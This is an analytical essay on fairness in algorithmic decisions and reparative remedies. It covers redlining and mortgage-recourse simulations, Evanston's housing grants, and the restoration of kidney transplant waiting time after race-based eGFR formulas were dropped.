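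Participants gave the equal-treatment algorithm the best ratings in both hiring and bail decisions. In hiring, they rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups 1.2 points lower for fairness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 points higher than the one that favoured privileged groups. In bail decisions, the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups scored 2 points below equal treatment and did not differ significantly from the one that favoured privileged groups.

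These averages combine groups with different views. For hiring, more liberal participants were more willing to trust and support an algorithm that favoured marginalised groups. For bail, participants of colour rated such an algorithm more highly than white participants did.

The researchers also gave some participants two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail, but this had no significant effect on how they rated any of the algorithms. The result is discouraging for reparative writers who hope people will accept repair once they know the history. However, the paragraphs were abstract and didn't name any group, and participants disagreed about which groups were marginalised. A specific account of what one company did to its applicants might have had more effect.

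Most people do not simply want to maximise total benefit either. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a poll of 144 Americans about an imaginary county that pays for rides to court, so that people don't go to jail for missing a hearing. Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides would presumably cost more. Only 19% of respondents chose the plan that would keep the most people out of jail overall, and the rest disagreed so widely about how to balance that aim against the distribution of rides that a developer could not have taken a single number for that balance from their answers.

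### What statistical equity leaves out

Statistical equity compensates for every gap, whatever its cause. In the COMPAS data, men reoffended more often than women by about 12 percentage points. A model that fully satisfied the formula would have to predict reoffending about 12 points more often for women than for men. Courts that relied on it would detain women who posed little danger, to make up for women having reoffended less in the past. Binns had already warned that parity could keep women in prison longer, and statistical equity goes further than parity because it reverses the gap instead of closing it.

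Mehrabi and colleagues could reply that they designed the formula to compensate for historical bias, so nobody should use it where there is none. That is reasonable, but then the developer must find out why the gap exists before using the formula, and the formula does not help with this.

The formula also ignores how many people the rates describe. Suppose the bank's records cover 1,000 past applicants from each group, and 300 in group A and 600 in group B got loans, a gap of 300. If 100 people from each group apply this month, the bank can satisfy the formula by approving 60 from group A and 30 from group B, which reduces the gap by 30. Even approving everyone in group A and nobody in group B would reduce it by only 100.

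Repeating the process doesn't solve the problem. If the bank adds each month's decisions to its records and applies the formula again, the corrections get smaller as the past rates converge. Group A is still 150 loans behind after nine months and never quite catches up. If the bank instead keeps using the original rates, it makes up all 300 loans in ten months and then continues to favour group A unless there is a stopping rule.

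Some researchers have tried to make fairness measures account for past decisions. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, argue that the fairness of a decision often depends on the decisions that came before it. They distinguish fairness in the long run from fairness at regular intervals or at every step. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (2024), from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, proposes methods that correct unfairness in past decisions while allowing for the effect of future ones. A bank that kept a running count of its decisions in this way could work towards making the 300 missing loans over several years, but it would still have to establish that it owed them.

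The formula also does not direct loans to the people the bank turned away. Some of them will have died or moved, and this month's applicants from group A may include people who arrived last year. The burden falls on new applicants from group B, who may never have benefited from the old policy. If the bank still has its files, it could write to the people it refused, or to their heirs, and offer them something. That would be much closer to repair than adjusting the rates for people it never refused.

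### Evidence that depends on injustice

A developer who wants to know whether a gap reflects injustice might start with the evidence behind each prediction. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) propose a test for this in *Evidence Without Injustice* and introduce it with two imaginary policing systems. One uses historical crime records to predict where crime will happen and sends patrols there. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches the nearby footage and directs officers to the scene. Both systems send more police to minority neighbourhoods, where past injustices such as segregation have concentrated crime, and expose innocent residents to more stops and searches.

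Loi and colleagues think the system based on crime records is still less fair, and that existing theories cannot explain why. The difference in fairness would remain even if the two systems were adjusted to have the same error rates. Hellman's objection to compounding an earlier injustice applies to both systems, since both further burden people already harmed by segregation.

Their explanation is that old crime records predict new crimes largely because of injustice, whereas a camera would record a crime just as well in a just society. The test has four steps:

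1. Identify the mechanism that makes the evidence relevant to the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice and ask whether the evidence would still indicate the outcome.
4. If it would, the evidence passes. If not, it fails.

Crime records can pass the test in some cases. Pickpockets work in busy stations because of the crowds and distractions, and they would do so in a just society too. A series of burglaries on one street over several nights would also be a reason to expect another in such a society. Loi and colleagues think COMPAS does badly on the test because it relies on information such as prior arrests, address and employment. A tool based on the seriousness of the current offence, or on a defendant's stated plan to flee, could pass.

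Evidence can pass even if it results from injustice. Suppose a drug works less well in people with type 2 diabetes, and poor access to healthy food and medical care has made diabetes more common in marginalised communities. In a just world, fewer people in these communities would have diabetes, but the drug would still work less well for those who did, so diabetes passes as evidence about the drug. Unstable housing fails because it predicts poor results only by making it harder for patients to store medicine and attend appointments.

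This limits how much the test can help someone like Darnell, who earns $47,000 because employers discriminated against him. People with higher incomes would also find it easier to repay loans in a just society, so income passes the test and the bank may count his low salary against him. His postcode probably fails, since Loi and colleagues expect that postcodes would stop predicting creditworthiness without segregation and racial inequality. The test can therefore identify suspicious proxies, but not injustice that has changed a person's actual ability to repay, which is the main problem with historical bias.

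When evidence fails, what an institution should do depends on how it wants to use that evidence. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution about using it to impose burdens, such as extra patrols or refusal of treatment, but they consider the failure an additional reason to use the same evidence to help people. A hospital could offer transport and housing support to the patients in unstable housing instead of denying them the drug. A city could use its crime records to decide where to install street lighting. By the same reasoning, a bank could use postcodes to decide where to offer help with deposits instead of using them to refuse loans.

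One objection is that nobody can imagine a society without segregation while holding everything else constant, because segregation has affected everything. Loi and colleagues reply that this goes too far, since cameras and drugs work the same way whatever a city's housing policy was. They accept that people cannot be certain about a world that never existed, but think reasonable confidence is enough.

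That works for cameras and probably for postcodes, but criminal records are harder. Loi and colleagues suggest that the link between past convictions and future crime could well disappear in a society without racial discrimination. This seems unlikely, because some people would still offend repeatedly for other reasons, such as addiction. Past convictions would probably lose only some of their predictive value, and a pass-or-fail test cannot represent a partial loss. It also doesn't produce a number, such as how many points to add to a score.

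### Different consequences for the same decision

An institution could change what a favourable decision is worth instead of changing who gets one. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) studies this in a mathematical model. It returns to the proof that, when base rates differ, equal error rates generally conflict with decisions that mean the same for every group. In this model, people consider how an algorithm will classify them before they decide how to behave, whereas fairness researchers usually treat base rates as fixed.

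Suppose a council gives a tax rebate to shopkeepers whom an algorithm classifies as following hygiene rules. The algorithm makes mistakes, so 80% of those who comply get the rebate, and so do 30% of those who don't. Complying therefore raises a shopkeeper's chance by 50 points. If the rebate is $1,000, complying is worth $500 to her, and she will do it if it costs her less than that. In general, a person complies when

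c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

where c is her cost of complying and r is the value of the favourable decision, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. TPR is the share of compliant people who get the favourable decision, and FPR is the share of non-compliant people who get it.

Suppose group A's shops are in older buildings, so that complying costs less than $500 for only 50% of group A, compared with 80% of group B. With the same rebate for everyone, 91% of the group B shopkeepers who receive it have complied, compared with 73% in group A. If another 30% of group A could comply for between $500 and $1,000, the council could double that group's rebate to $2,000. Then 80% of each group would comply, the error rates would still be equal, and 91% of rebate recipients in each group would have complied. But shopkeepers with the same classification would receive different amounts depending on their group.

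Penn and Patty prove that, under mild conditions, this can always work in their model without discouraging anyone from complying. If costs are higher throughout one group, different stakes are also necessary. In their example, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any reward, and rewarding only the second group raises its rate to 50%.

Equal stakes can equalise compliance when neither group has higher costs throughout. In one example, a large enough reward, the same for everyone, raises compliance to 84% in both groups. But in another, the only equal stakes that work penalise people for complying. This is levelling down again, as compliance falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both.

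The proof has practical limits. Penn and Patty equalise the error rates by partly randomising the decisions, and in their construction half of the people who don't comply still get the favourable decision. They offer this construction only to show that a solution exists. The model also applies only where people can still change their behaviour, as with paying taxes or following regulations, so it doesn't cover a defendant whose score depends on an arrest ten years ago.

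The higher rebate may also exclude some people it should help, since a group B shopkeeper in an equally old building would get half as much as her neighbour from group A. The council could avoid this by paying according to the age of the building, as governments already scale some benefits and fines to income. It could also lower the cost of complying by helping to pay for renovations. Penn and Patty adjust the stakes instead, partly because an institution may be unable to observe or change what compliance costs people.

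They connect their model to reparative proposals, including that of Davis and colleagues, but do not say whether unequal stakes are ever the right remedy. By the definitions used here, the model is a method for equity. The rebate depends on what it costs people to comply today, so a council that had once forced group A into the older buildings would pay the same amount as one that had never wronged anybody.

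## Simulations of repair in mortgage lending

Research on American mortgages starts from a documented wrong, the exclusion of Black families from government-backed home loans. Statistical equity and Penn and Patty's unequal rebates, by contrast, use no information about who wronged whom. In *Beyond Fairness*, So, Lohia and colleagues (2022) trace what happened to the neighbourhoods that federal appraisers rated worst in the 1930s and estimate what it would cost to get today's rejected Black applicants a mortgage on good terms.

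### Redlining and what came after it

Redlining means refusing people mortgages, or the insurance that makes lenders willing to offer them, because of where they live, and especially the race of their neighbors. Two federal agencies from the Great Depression are central to its history. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), founded in 1933, refinanced the mortgages of struggling homeowners. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), founded a year later, insured new mortgages and required lenders to offer lower rates and longer terms in return.

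Between 1935 and 1940, HOLC drew maps of 239 cities that graded each neighbourhood from A, the safest for lenders, to D, which it coloured red. Race could decide the grade. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) cites an area of Tacoma that, according to its appraiser, might have earned a low C if fewer Black and immigrant families had lived there. The FHA refused to insure mortgages in such neighbourhoods. Racial covenants in property deeds kept Black buyers out of many others, and those who did buy often had to accept predatory terms.

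The Fair Housing Act of 1968 outlawed redlining, and in the 1970s the Federal Housing Administration began to insure mortgages for Black buyers, but on worse terms than white families had received. Most of these mortgages were in segregated neighbourhoods where decades of disinvestment had left many houses in poor condition. The historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor calls this "predatory inclusion". Lenders later targeted the same neighbourhoods with higher-interest subprime loans, and many owners lost their homes in the foreclosure crisis around 2008. In 2019, median wealth was $184,000 for white Americans and $23,000 for Black Americans.

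This history affects the two numbers that matter most in a mortgage decision. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the price of the home, so it is higher for buyers with little saved for a down payment. The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes to debt payments. So and colleagues cite research showing that online lenders approve white and non-white applicants at equal rates when these ratios and other characteristics are the same. That is equal treatment, but a family whose grandparents could not get an FHA loan is less likely to have the down payment.

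### Comparing red neighbourhoods with others nearby

D-graded neighbourhoods were usually poorer to begin with, so their later poverty doesn't show that the grade or the attitudes behind it did any damage. So and colleagues deal with this by matching:

1. For each D neighbourhood, they find the nearest neighbourhoods with better grades, up to 100 of them and no more than 15 km away. For one in Boston, these would include parts of Cambridge and Brookline.
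2. They estimate how likely each neighbourhood was to get a D, given its population, density, rents, segregation, share of white residents and age of buildings in 1940. This probability is called a propensity score.
3. They compare D neighbourhoods with others that had similar scores, and follow the differences until 2016.

Homes in D neighbourhoods were worth less than those in the matched neighbourhoods throughout the period. In the earliest estimates, the ten-year return on owning a home was 16 to 20 percentage points lower. Non-white homeownership rose sharply after 1968, especially in D neighbourhoods, where the rate was about 10 points higher than in the matched ones, so the new owners were buying mostly where homes were worth least. The gap in returns closed after the Fair Housing Act and at times reversed, but by 2016 it was about as wide as before the Act.

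So and colleagues attribute the narrowing of the gaps in the 2000s to subprime lending and gentrification, and the later widening to foreclosures. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers don't test either. If rising and falling home values both count as signs of exploitation, it is hard to see what result would have counted as evidence against exploitation.

The matching is also weak because it uses data from 1940, when HOLC had already drawn most of its maps, and does not match on home values. Some of the gap may therefore predate the grades. So and colleagues acknowledge that the historical records are too scarce to isolate the effect of a D grade, and offer the study as support for other research on the wealth gap rather than as proof.

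### Whether the maps caused the harm

Economists and historians disagree about how much the maps themselves mattered. Aaronson and colleagues compare homes on either side of a line between two grades, usually within a few blocks of each other. They weight a set of comparison boundaries to match the earlier patterns of race and housing, because even close neighbours differed before the maps. They estimate that the maps explain 15 to 30% of the gap in homeownership between C and D neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, and 40% of the gap in house values. Along the lines between B and C, where hardly any Black people had lived before the maps, the maps explain about half of both gaps.

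*New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2022) uses more than 16,000 digitised loan records from Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. It finds that the maps drawn by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) had little effect on where HOLC lent or where the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insured loans. According to the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), HOLC had made 90% of its loans before it started mapping, and Black homeowners had received a roughly proportionate share of them. The FHA excluded Black borrowers and inner-city neighbourhoods from the start. In Baltimore it insured loans for only 25 Black households between 1935 and 1940, many of them in an upscale Black neighbourhood whose covenants barred white residents.

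Both findings could be right if private lenders used the maps or copied the method. The Metropole's *Pair HOLC Maps with FHA Maps to Tell a More Complete Story* (2023) describes how the board that oversaw HOLC held mapping workshops with several hundred institutions, using HOLC's maps as the model. Aaronson and colleagues concede that nobody will probably ever find out how many lenders saw HOLC's own maps. Their best evidence comes from HOLC's decision to map only cities with at least 40,000 people. Cities just above that size later had lower homeownership, house values and rents than cities just below it. The FHA's policies can't easily explain this difference unless they also changed at 40,000 people, but the comparison covers only small cities.

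So and colleagues avoid much of the dispute by treating a D grade as a sign of how the government and the property industry saw a neighbourhood. For a claim against the federal government, it hardly matters which agency did the damage, and the evidence against the FHA is strong. It matters more for identifying who was wronged. A list of HOLC's red areas would miss Black families the FHA turned away elsewhere, and the FHA's own maps have not survived.

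### The price of reversing a refusal

Actionable recourse is a change within someone's power that would turn a model's refusal into an approval, such as paying off a credit card. So and colleagues adapt a method that Ustun, Spangher and Liu published in 2019, but ask how much a government would have to pay to make the change for a rejected applicant.

They trained a model on records of 3.1 million applications for conventional mortgages and 826,000 for FHA-insured ones, which American lenders had to report for 2020. The model predicts whether an applicant will get a prime loan, meaning one with an interest rate less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark. It gives each fact about the applicant a weight and adds them up:

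score = b + w₁ × (loan-to-value ratio) + w₂ × (debt-to-income ratio) + other weighted facts

Here b is a constant, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights the model learned for the two ratios. If the score is too low, the applicant does not get a prime loan. A program then lowers the two ratios in small steps until the score is high enough, while keeping income, property value and everything else the same.

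For instance, someone who wants to borrow $85,000 for a $100,000 home has a loan-to-value ratio of 85%. If the model would accept 80%, the government needs to add to her down payment:

(0.85 − 0.80) × $100,000 = $5,000

Debt works similarly, except that the cost is monthly. Suppose she earns $5,000 a month and spends $2,250 of it on debt payments, a debt-to-income ratio of 45%. Lowering the ratio to 40% would cost $250 a month.

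| | Conventional loans | FHA-insured loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants refused by the model | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Refusals that help could reverse | 39,028 | 45,055 |
| Refusals that it could not | 2,802 | 7,918 |
| Total for down payments | $891 million | None |
| Total for debts, per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |

FHA-insured loans require a down payment of only 3.5%, and So and colleagues found no case in which a larger one would have changed the decision. All the help therefore goes towards debts, at an average of $578 a month per person. For conventional loans, they report averages of $41,256 for down payments and $205 a month for debts. These two averages are for different people, since about 21,600 applicants would need the down payment and about 17,500 the monthly support, which together roughly account for the 39,028.

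The monthly figures do not specify how long the support would last. The FHA support would cost $312 million a year, and a year of it might leave a borrower with most of her debt. For example, So and colleagues describe a $40,000 car loan with payments of $200 a month. A year's support would cover $2,400 of it.

### How far to trust the estimate

The model seems to refuse prime loans much more often than real lenders did. Black applicants made up 4.34% of the conventional applications, or about 135,000 people, so the model refused a prime loan to roughly 31% of them. Lenders approved 96% of all conventional applications, and only about 4% were subprime, so at most about 8% of all applicants failed to get a prime loan. The rate for Black applicants was probably higher, but it would have to be almost four times as high to match the model. Some of the $891 million may therefore be for people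 who got a prime loan without help.

So and colleagues call their estimate a minimum because it leaves out people who never applied, including those who expected a refusal. That would be right if their model refused the same people as real lenders did. But it refuses different people, which raises the estimate, and nobody knows whether this error is larger than the one from leaving out non-applicants.

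The public records also lack credit scores, which are among the most important factors in a lending decision. As So and colleagues point out, a reparations scheme couldn't change anyone's credit history anyway. But the model may still count a refusal as reversible when the real reason was a string of missed payments, which a bigger down payment might not overcome. The researchers also assume that all lenders use the same model, whereas an applicant whom one bank turns down may get a loan from another.

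The model does not use race, because lenders are generally not allowed to, but it does use the percentage of minority residents in the applicant's census tract, the tract's income and the age of its housing. Loi and colleagues would probably object to these variables for the same reason they object to postcodes. If living in a Black neighbourhood counts against applicants in the model, it would be cheaper to stop using that information than to spend public money offsetting its effect.

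A larger problem is that the cost of reversing a refusal doesn't measure what anyone lost. Suppose two sisters with identical savings histories each apply to borrow 85% of the price of a home, one priced at $100,000 and the other at $200,000. Redlining cost their family a single sum, but if approval requires borrowing no more than 80%, the first sister gets $5,000, the second gets $10,000, and a third who already qualifies for a loan gets nothing.

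A counterfactual baseline, an estimate of how people would have fared without the wrong, would avoid this problem. So et al. say a reparative approach should start with one, but they don't use any numbers from their study of neighbourhoods to calculate costs. Their calculation also covers every Black applicant the model rejects, including someone who moved to the United States last year. It is useful for estimating the cost of helping people overcome a present obstacle, which is closer to equity than to repair, even though the reason for helping is historical.

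### Evanston's $25,000

Evanston, a city just north of Chicago, has a reparations scheme based on past housing discrimination. In 2021 it became the first American city to approve reparations for Black residents, and it has pledged $10 million over a decade. According to the federal housing department, HUD, grants of up to $25,000 are for Black people who lived there as adults between 1919 and 1969, their adult descendants, and others who can prove they experienced housing discrimination. Recipients could spend the money on a down payment, an existing mortgage or repairs.

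So and colleagues tested the grant on Cook County, which includes both Evanston and Chicago. Of 1,843 Black applicants whom the model refused a conventional loan, only 500, or 27.1%, could have reversed the decision by adding $25,000 to their down payment. The average amount needed was $33,289. The grant helped a larger share of applicants for FHA-insured loans, where 1,513 of 2,266 could have qualified by spending it on their debts. It would cover about $1,040 a month for two years, while the mortgage would usually run for thirty.

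So and colleagues suggest that Evanston might need to offer more. This follows if the grant is meant only to get people prime mortgages, but it also compensates people who already own a home or don't want one. *This city led the way on reparations for Black people* (Florido, 2026) describes a family using its grant to turn a basement into an apartment for a son, which would count as a failure in the model. The test also covers a whole county, most of whose residents have no claim on Evanston.

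Evanston at first rejected cash payments because state and federal taxes would have reduced them, but it has since begun to make such payments. *Illinois city hands out $25K cash payments to 44 Black residents* (Nelson, 2026) reports a round of them in February 2026. By October, Robin Rue Simmons, who leads the city's reparations committee, was promoting the approach in more than 100 communities, though the Justice Department had asked to join a lawsuit against it (WTTW News, *Evanston Reparations Leader Looks to Spread Local Approach to Other Communities*, 2026). Evanston's $10 million would pay for 400 grants of $25,000 each.

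### After the loan

The simulation stops when the model approves a loan, but a family builds wealth only if it can keep up the payments. So and colleagues expect critics to say that easier approval could lead to another foreclosure crisis. They reply that an earlier study found that subprime terms caused more foreclosures than borrowers' own circumstances did. This is a good reason to insist on prime loans, but it doesn't show how many of the 39,028 would default. Someone who puts a $41,256 grant into a house and then loses the house to foreclosure could end up with nothing.

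*Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) considers how lenders could soften the penalty for late payments at this stage, since a single one can lower a borrower's credit score and make her next loan harder to get. It also considers forbearance, which lets borrowers pause their payments in a crisis. Forbearance reduced inequality during the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many minority and low-income borrowers used it to keep cash in reserve and pay off more pressing debts. A scheme that spent its whole budget on down payments could not fund these measures.

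Even a large one-off payment might not close the racial wealth gap for good, because white Americans' wealth would go on growing faster. So and colleagues cite research by Derenoncourt and others on the gap since 1860, which found that it had almost stopped narrowing by 1950. The researchers also found housing to be the largest factor in the gap, which is a reason to help people buy homes that hold their value.

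### Help for people or for places

American lenders have been able to offer such help through special purpose credit programs, which give better terms to borrowers from groups that have suffered economic disadvantage. According to the Urban Institute's *The Special Purpose Credit Program Data Toolkit* (2024), these programs can be "people based", offering credit to individual borrowers, or "place based", offering credit in areas where many of those borrowers live. A people-based program can be race-conscious, for example by admitting only Black applicants, or race-neutral, using criteria such as income or place.

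In *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, So and D'Ignazio (2023) used a predictive model to compare how race-neutral and race-conscious programs would perform if they were available nationwide. They found that race-conscious programs for individuals would be two to three times as effective as other existing forms at closing the racial gap in housing wealth.

A program that selects people by race will nearly always do better on a measure of racial gaps than one open to everyone in an area, so the interesting part of this result is the size of the advantage. Suppose a lender has 100 grants for an area where 40% of the buyers are Black. If it offers them to everyone there, about 40 go to Black buyers. If it offers them only to Black buyers, all 100 do, and none of the money adds to white families' housing wealth.

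That effect is measured relative to race-neutral programs, so it doesn't show how much of the racial wealth gap a program would close. If race-neutral programs closed 2% of the gap, a program two to three times as effective would close 4 to 6%. White Americans have about six times as much wealth as Black Americans, so a program could easily outperform race-neutral ones and still leave most of the gap in place.

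The finding also doesn't show which program does more to repair a wrong, partly because philosophers disagree about what reparations are (Zhang, 2023, *Redress and worldmaking*). Race is an imperfect guide to who has a claim to repair, since a race-based program would include a Black family that arrived last year. A place-based program would include white newcomers to a redlined street and miss Black families who had moved away. Evanston's rule, based on who lived in the city before 1970, is more precise than either, but a national lender would need far more records to apply it.

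In a later interview with Boyer, in *Access to Housing and Technology that Repairs*, So argues more generally that removing bias from algorithms is not enough, and that little will change unless programs openly treat people differently, for example by giving more down payment help to groups that faced discrimination in the past. Lenders charge more to borrowers with small down payments because they see them as riskier, so people who have less because of past discrimination also pay more interest. His simulations support the narrower claim that race-conscious programs would reduce a racial gap faster. They don't compare these programs with a much larger race-neutral one, which might close as much of the gap at a higher cost.

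The national program that So and D'Ignazio modelled has become less likely. *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (Place, 2026) reports that federal regulators issued guidance against special purpose credit programs in August 2026, after some banks had dropped theirs. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that a revised federal rule bars certain types of these programs and that two groups sued over it in October.

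The Washington Covenant Homeownership Program is So's example of reparative technology. Washington State first studied how racial covenants had kept people from buying homes there, then used the findings to pass a law that helps people with down payments.

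## The correction of kidney transplant waiting times

Hospitals across the United States have corrected the waiting times of Black patients who need a kidney transplant, a kind of repair that the mortgage researchers could only simulate. For more than twenty years, the standard formulas estimated higher kidney function for Black patients than for other patients with the same blood test results, which delayed the start of their official waiting time. Since January 2023, every transplant program has had to identify the Black patients on its list who lost waiting time this way and restore it.

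### How a multiplier cost patients time

Kidneys filter waste from the blood at a rate called the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), expressed in millilitres per minute. A healthy adult under 60 has a GFR above 90. Measuring GFR directly involves infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly it leaves the body in urine, so doctors usually estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The estimate, or eGFR, also depends on age and sex, and until recently laboratories commonly adjusted it for race.

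The adjustment goes back to a 1999 formula that multiplied every Black patient's result by 1.18. A later version used 1.21, and its 2009 successor used 1.159. The developers of the 1999 formula had data on 1,628 patients, 187 of them Black. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, study staff decided who was Black without explicit criteria, probably by looking at skin colour. Black patients had higher creatinine on average, which the developers attributed to greater muscle mass. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call this explanation a misconception with no evidence behind it.

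A small difference in eGFR can matter a great deal on the waiting list. Poff (2022) explains in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* that waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney. An adult on the list starts to accrue waiting time once her eGFR is 20 or below or she begins dialysis.

Suppose a laboratory using the 2009 formula reports an eGFR of 23 for a Black patient. Without the multiplier, the result would be

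23 / 1.159 ≈ 19.8

A white patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine would have a reported figure of 19.8 and could start accruing waiting time at once. The Black patient would have to wait until her reported figure dropped to 20, when the figure without the multiplier would be 17.3. If that figure was falling by 1.5 points a year, she would lose about 21 months of waiting time, and she would lose more if her kidneys were failing more slowly.

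There is some evidence that this happened in practice. Healio's *Black patients coded nonblack in GFR estimation waitlisted earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) reports a study by Chu and colleagues in which Black patients whose GFR estimates treated them as non-Black joined the waiting list earlier. These patients may have differed from other Black patients in other ways, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic.

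### Whether the multiplier was an error

Not everyone agrees that there was anything to repair. Williams (2023) argues in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* that the multiplier corrected for a real difference in average creatinine. On this view, the old formulas led doctors to recommend the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same directly measured kidney function.

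Comparisons with direct measurement mostly count against Williams. HealthDay's *Studies Evaluate Accuracy of eGFR Equations That Omit Race* describes one in which the race-based formula overestimated GFR by a median of 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 in others, so it did make Black patients look healthier than they were. But a formula without race gave results that were too low for Black patients and too high for everyone else. In England, *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* found that removing the Black multiplier did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) found that the common estimates matched direct measurements poorly in 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease.

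This suggests that the multiplier was too large but does not show that the correct value was exactly 1. Some patients may therefore have received more credit than they would have under an accurate measurement.

To make the formula that American kidney specialists recommended in 2021, researchers refitted the whole equation without race rather than just deleting the multiplier. This changed the results for all patients, so it would not give exactly 19.8 in the example above. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults would no longer count as having chronic kidney disease under the new formula. Some non-Black patients will therefore probably reach 20 a little later than they would have under the old one.

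### Giving the time back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the American waiting list, barred race-based formulas on 27 July 2022. This helped future patients, but it left people already in the queue where the old formulas had put them. A second policy took effect on 5 January 2023 and gave each kidney transplant program a year to do the following:

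1. Tell everyone on its list about the policy.
2. Search for old laboratory results for each candidate registered as Black or African American.
3. Look for a result that was above 20 with the race adjustment and would have been 20 or below without it.
4. Apply to OPTN to backdate the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test.
5. Tell candidates whether they qualified, and sign a statement by 3 January 2024 that it had finished the work.

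Good Morning America's *New race-neutral kidney evaluation moves thousands* describes a patient named Evans, whose waiting-time start date moved from April 2019 to 2015. She learned in 2023 that she had been waiting for eight years instead of four.

Many old laboratory reports printed one result for Black patients and another for everyone else, so staff could read off the second result. Where a report gave only the race-based figure, they could recalculate it with any formula that left out race.

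OPTN considered giving every affected patient the same amount of time but rejected the idea because the formula had delayed some people much longer than others. This was a good decision, since a standard award would have been far too large or too small for many of them. Of the patients who later received credit, a quarter gained less than 0.9 years and a quarter gained more than 3. Evanston capped its housing grants at $25,000 regardless of how much a family had lost.

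The committees that drafted the policy also wanted a link between the formula and the delay. A patient whose reported eGFR of 22 became 19 without the adjustment would qualify, but one whose result went from 14 to 11 would not, because both results were below 20. Some committee members wanted to exclude patients on dialysis, arguing that doctors refer people of all races too late. Others replied that a race-based result could itself cause a late referral, and the committees decided not to exclude these patients.

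The first draft of the policy made the correction voluntary. OPTN made it compulsory after most public comments on the subject asked for that, but adopted fairly weak checks on compliance. Members of the working group had wanted each program to submit a list of which Black candidates qualified and which did not. Collecting those data would have required another round of public comment, so the committees accepted a signed statement instead. This allowed the policy to start sooner but made it harder to find people whom a program had wrongly passed over.

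### What happened to transplant rates

Khazanchi and colleagues published the main evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a rate before and after a policy starts. Their data covered 181,314 adult candidates from January 2022 to June 2025. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates received extra waiting time. The median gain was 1.7 years, and the total was 51,061 years.

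| | Black candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | 56,344 | 124,970 |
| Change in transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy began | +5.3 | −0.6 |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.5 to 7.0 | −1.8 to 0.7 |
| Trend afterwards, per month | −0.10 | −0.10 |

(HCPLive prints the change for other candidates as 0.6, but the middle of its confidence interval is about −0.6, so a minus sign has probably gone missing.)

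The 5.3 figure is almost certainly a monthly rate. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counts 16,488 transplants to Black patients in the two years after the July 2022 ban, or 687 a month. About 27,000 Black registrations were on the list at any one time, so the rate was 25 transplants a month per 1,000 registrations, up from 21 in the previous two years. An extra 5.3 a month is consistent with that rise. An extra 5.3 a year would mean only about 140 more transplants annually, but the actual increase was about 1,250.

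The comparison with other candidates makes it more likely that the policy caused the rise. More organ donors, for example, should have raised the rate for everyone, but it jumped only for Black candidates. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with a different method. It adjusted for differences between candidates, such as age, diagnosis and insurance, and compared the 14 months before the policy with the 14 months after it. The rate of transplants from deceased donors rose for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races.

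This design can't separate the policy's effect from those of other changes that affected mainly Black candidates at about the same time. One such change, the ban on race-based formulas, came in the middle of the only year of pre-policy data that Khazanchi and colleagues had. Li found that the share of new Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6% after the ban, though the two policies overlap in those figures as well. The ban may therefore account for some of the 5.3.

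The correction was also gradual. OPTN's *6 Month Waiting Time Modification 1 Year Race Neutral eGFR Monitoring Report* counts 6,103 completed modifications by 5 July 2023, when only 12 of 232 programs had signed their statements. It is safer to read the 5.3 as a rough measure of the gain than as evidence of a sudden jump in January.

The study also does not identify which patients received a transplant because of the policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the people who received credit had a new kidney by the end of the study, but many of them would have got one anyway.

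Simple before-and-after comparisons are even less reliable. Li reports that a Black candidate's chance of getting a deceased donor's kidney within a year of listing rose by 3.2 percentage points after the ban, and presents this as a sign of success. But the chance for Asian candidates, who received no credit, rose by 3.3 points. Deaths on the waiting list also fell for every group, by about 17% for Black candidates and 19% for white ones. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credits "undoubtedly saved the lives" of Black patients. The credits may have saved some individuals, but the national death rates don't show such an effect.

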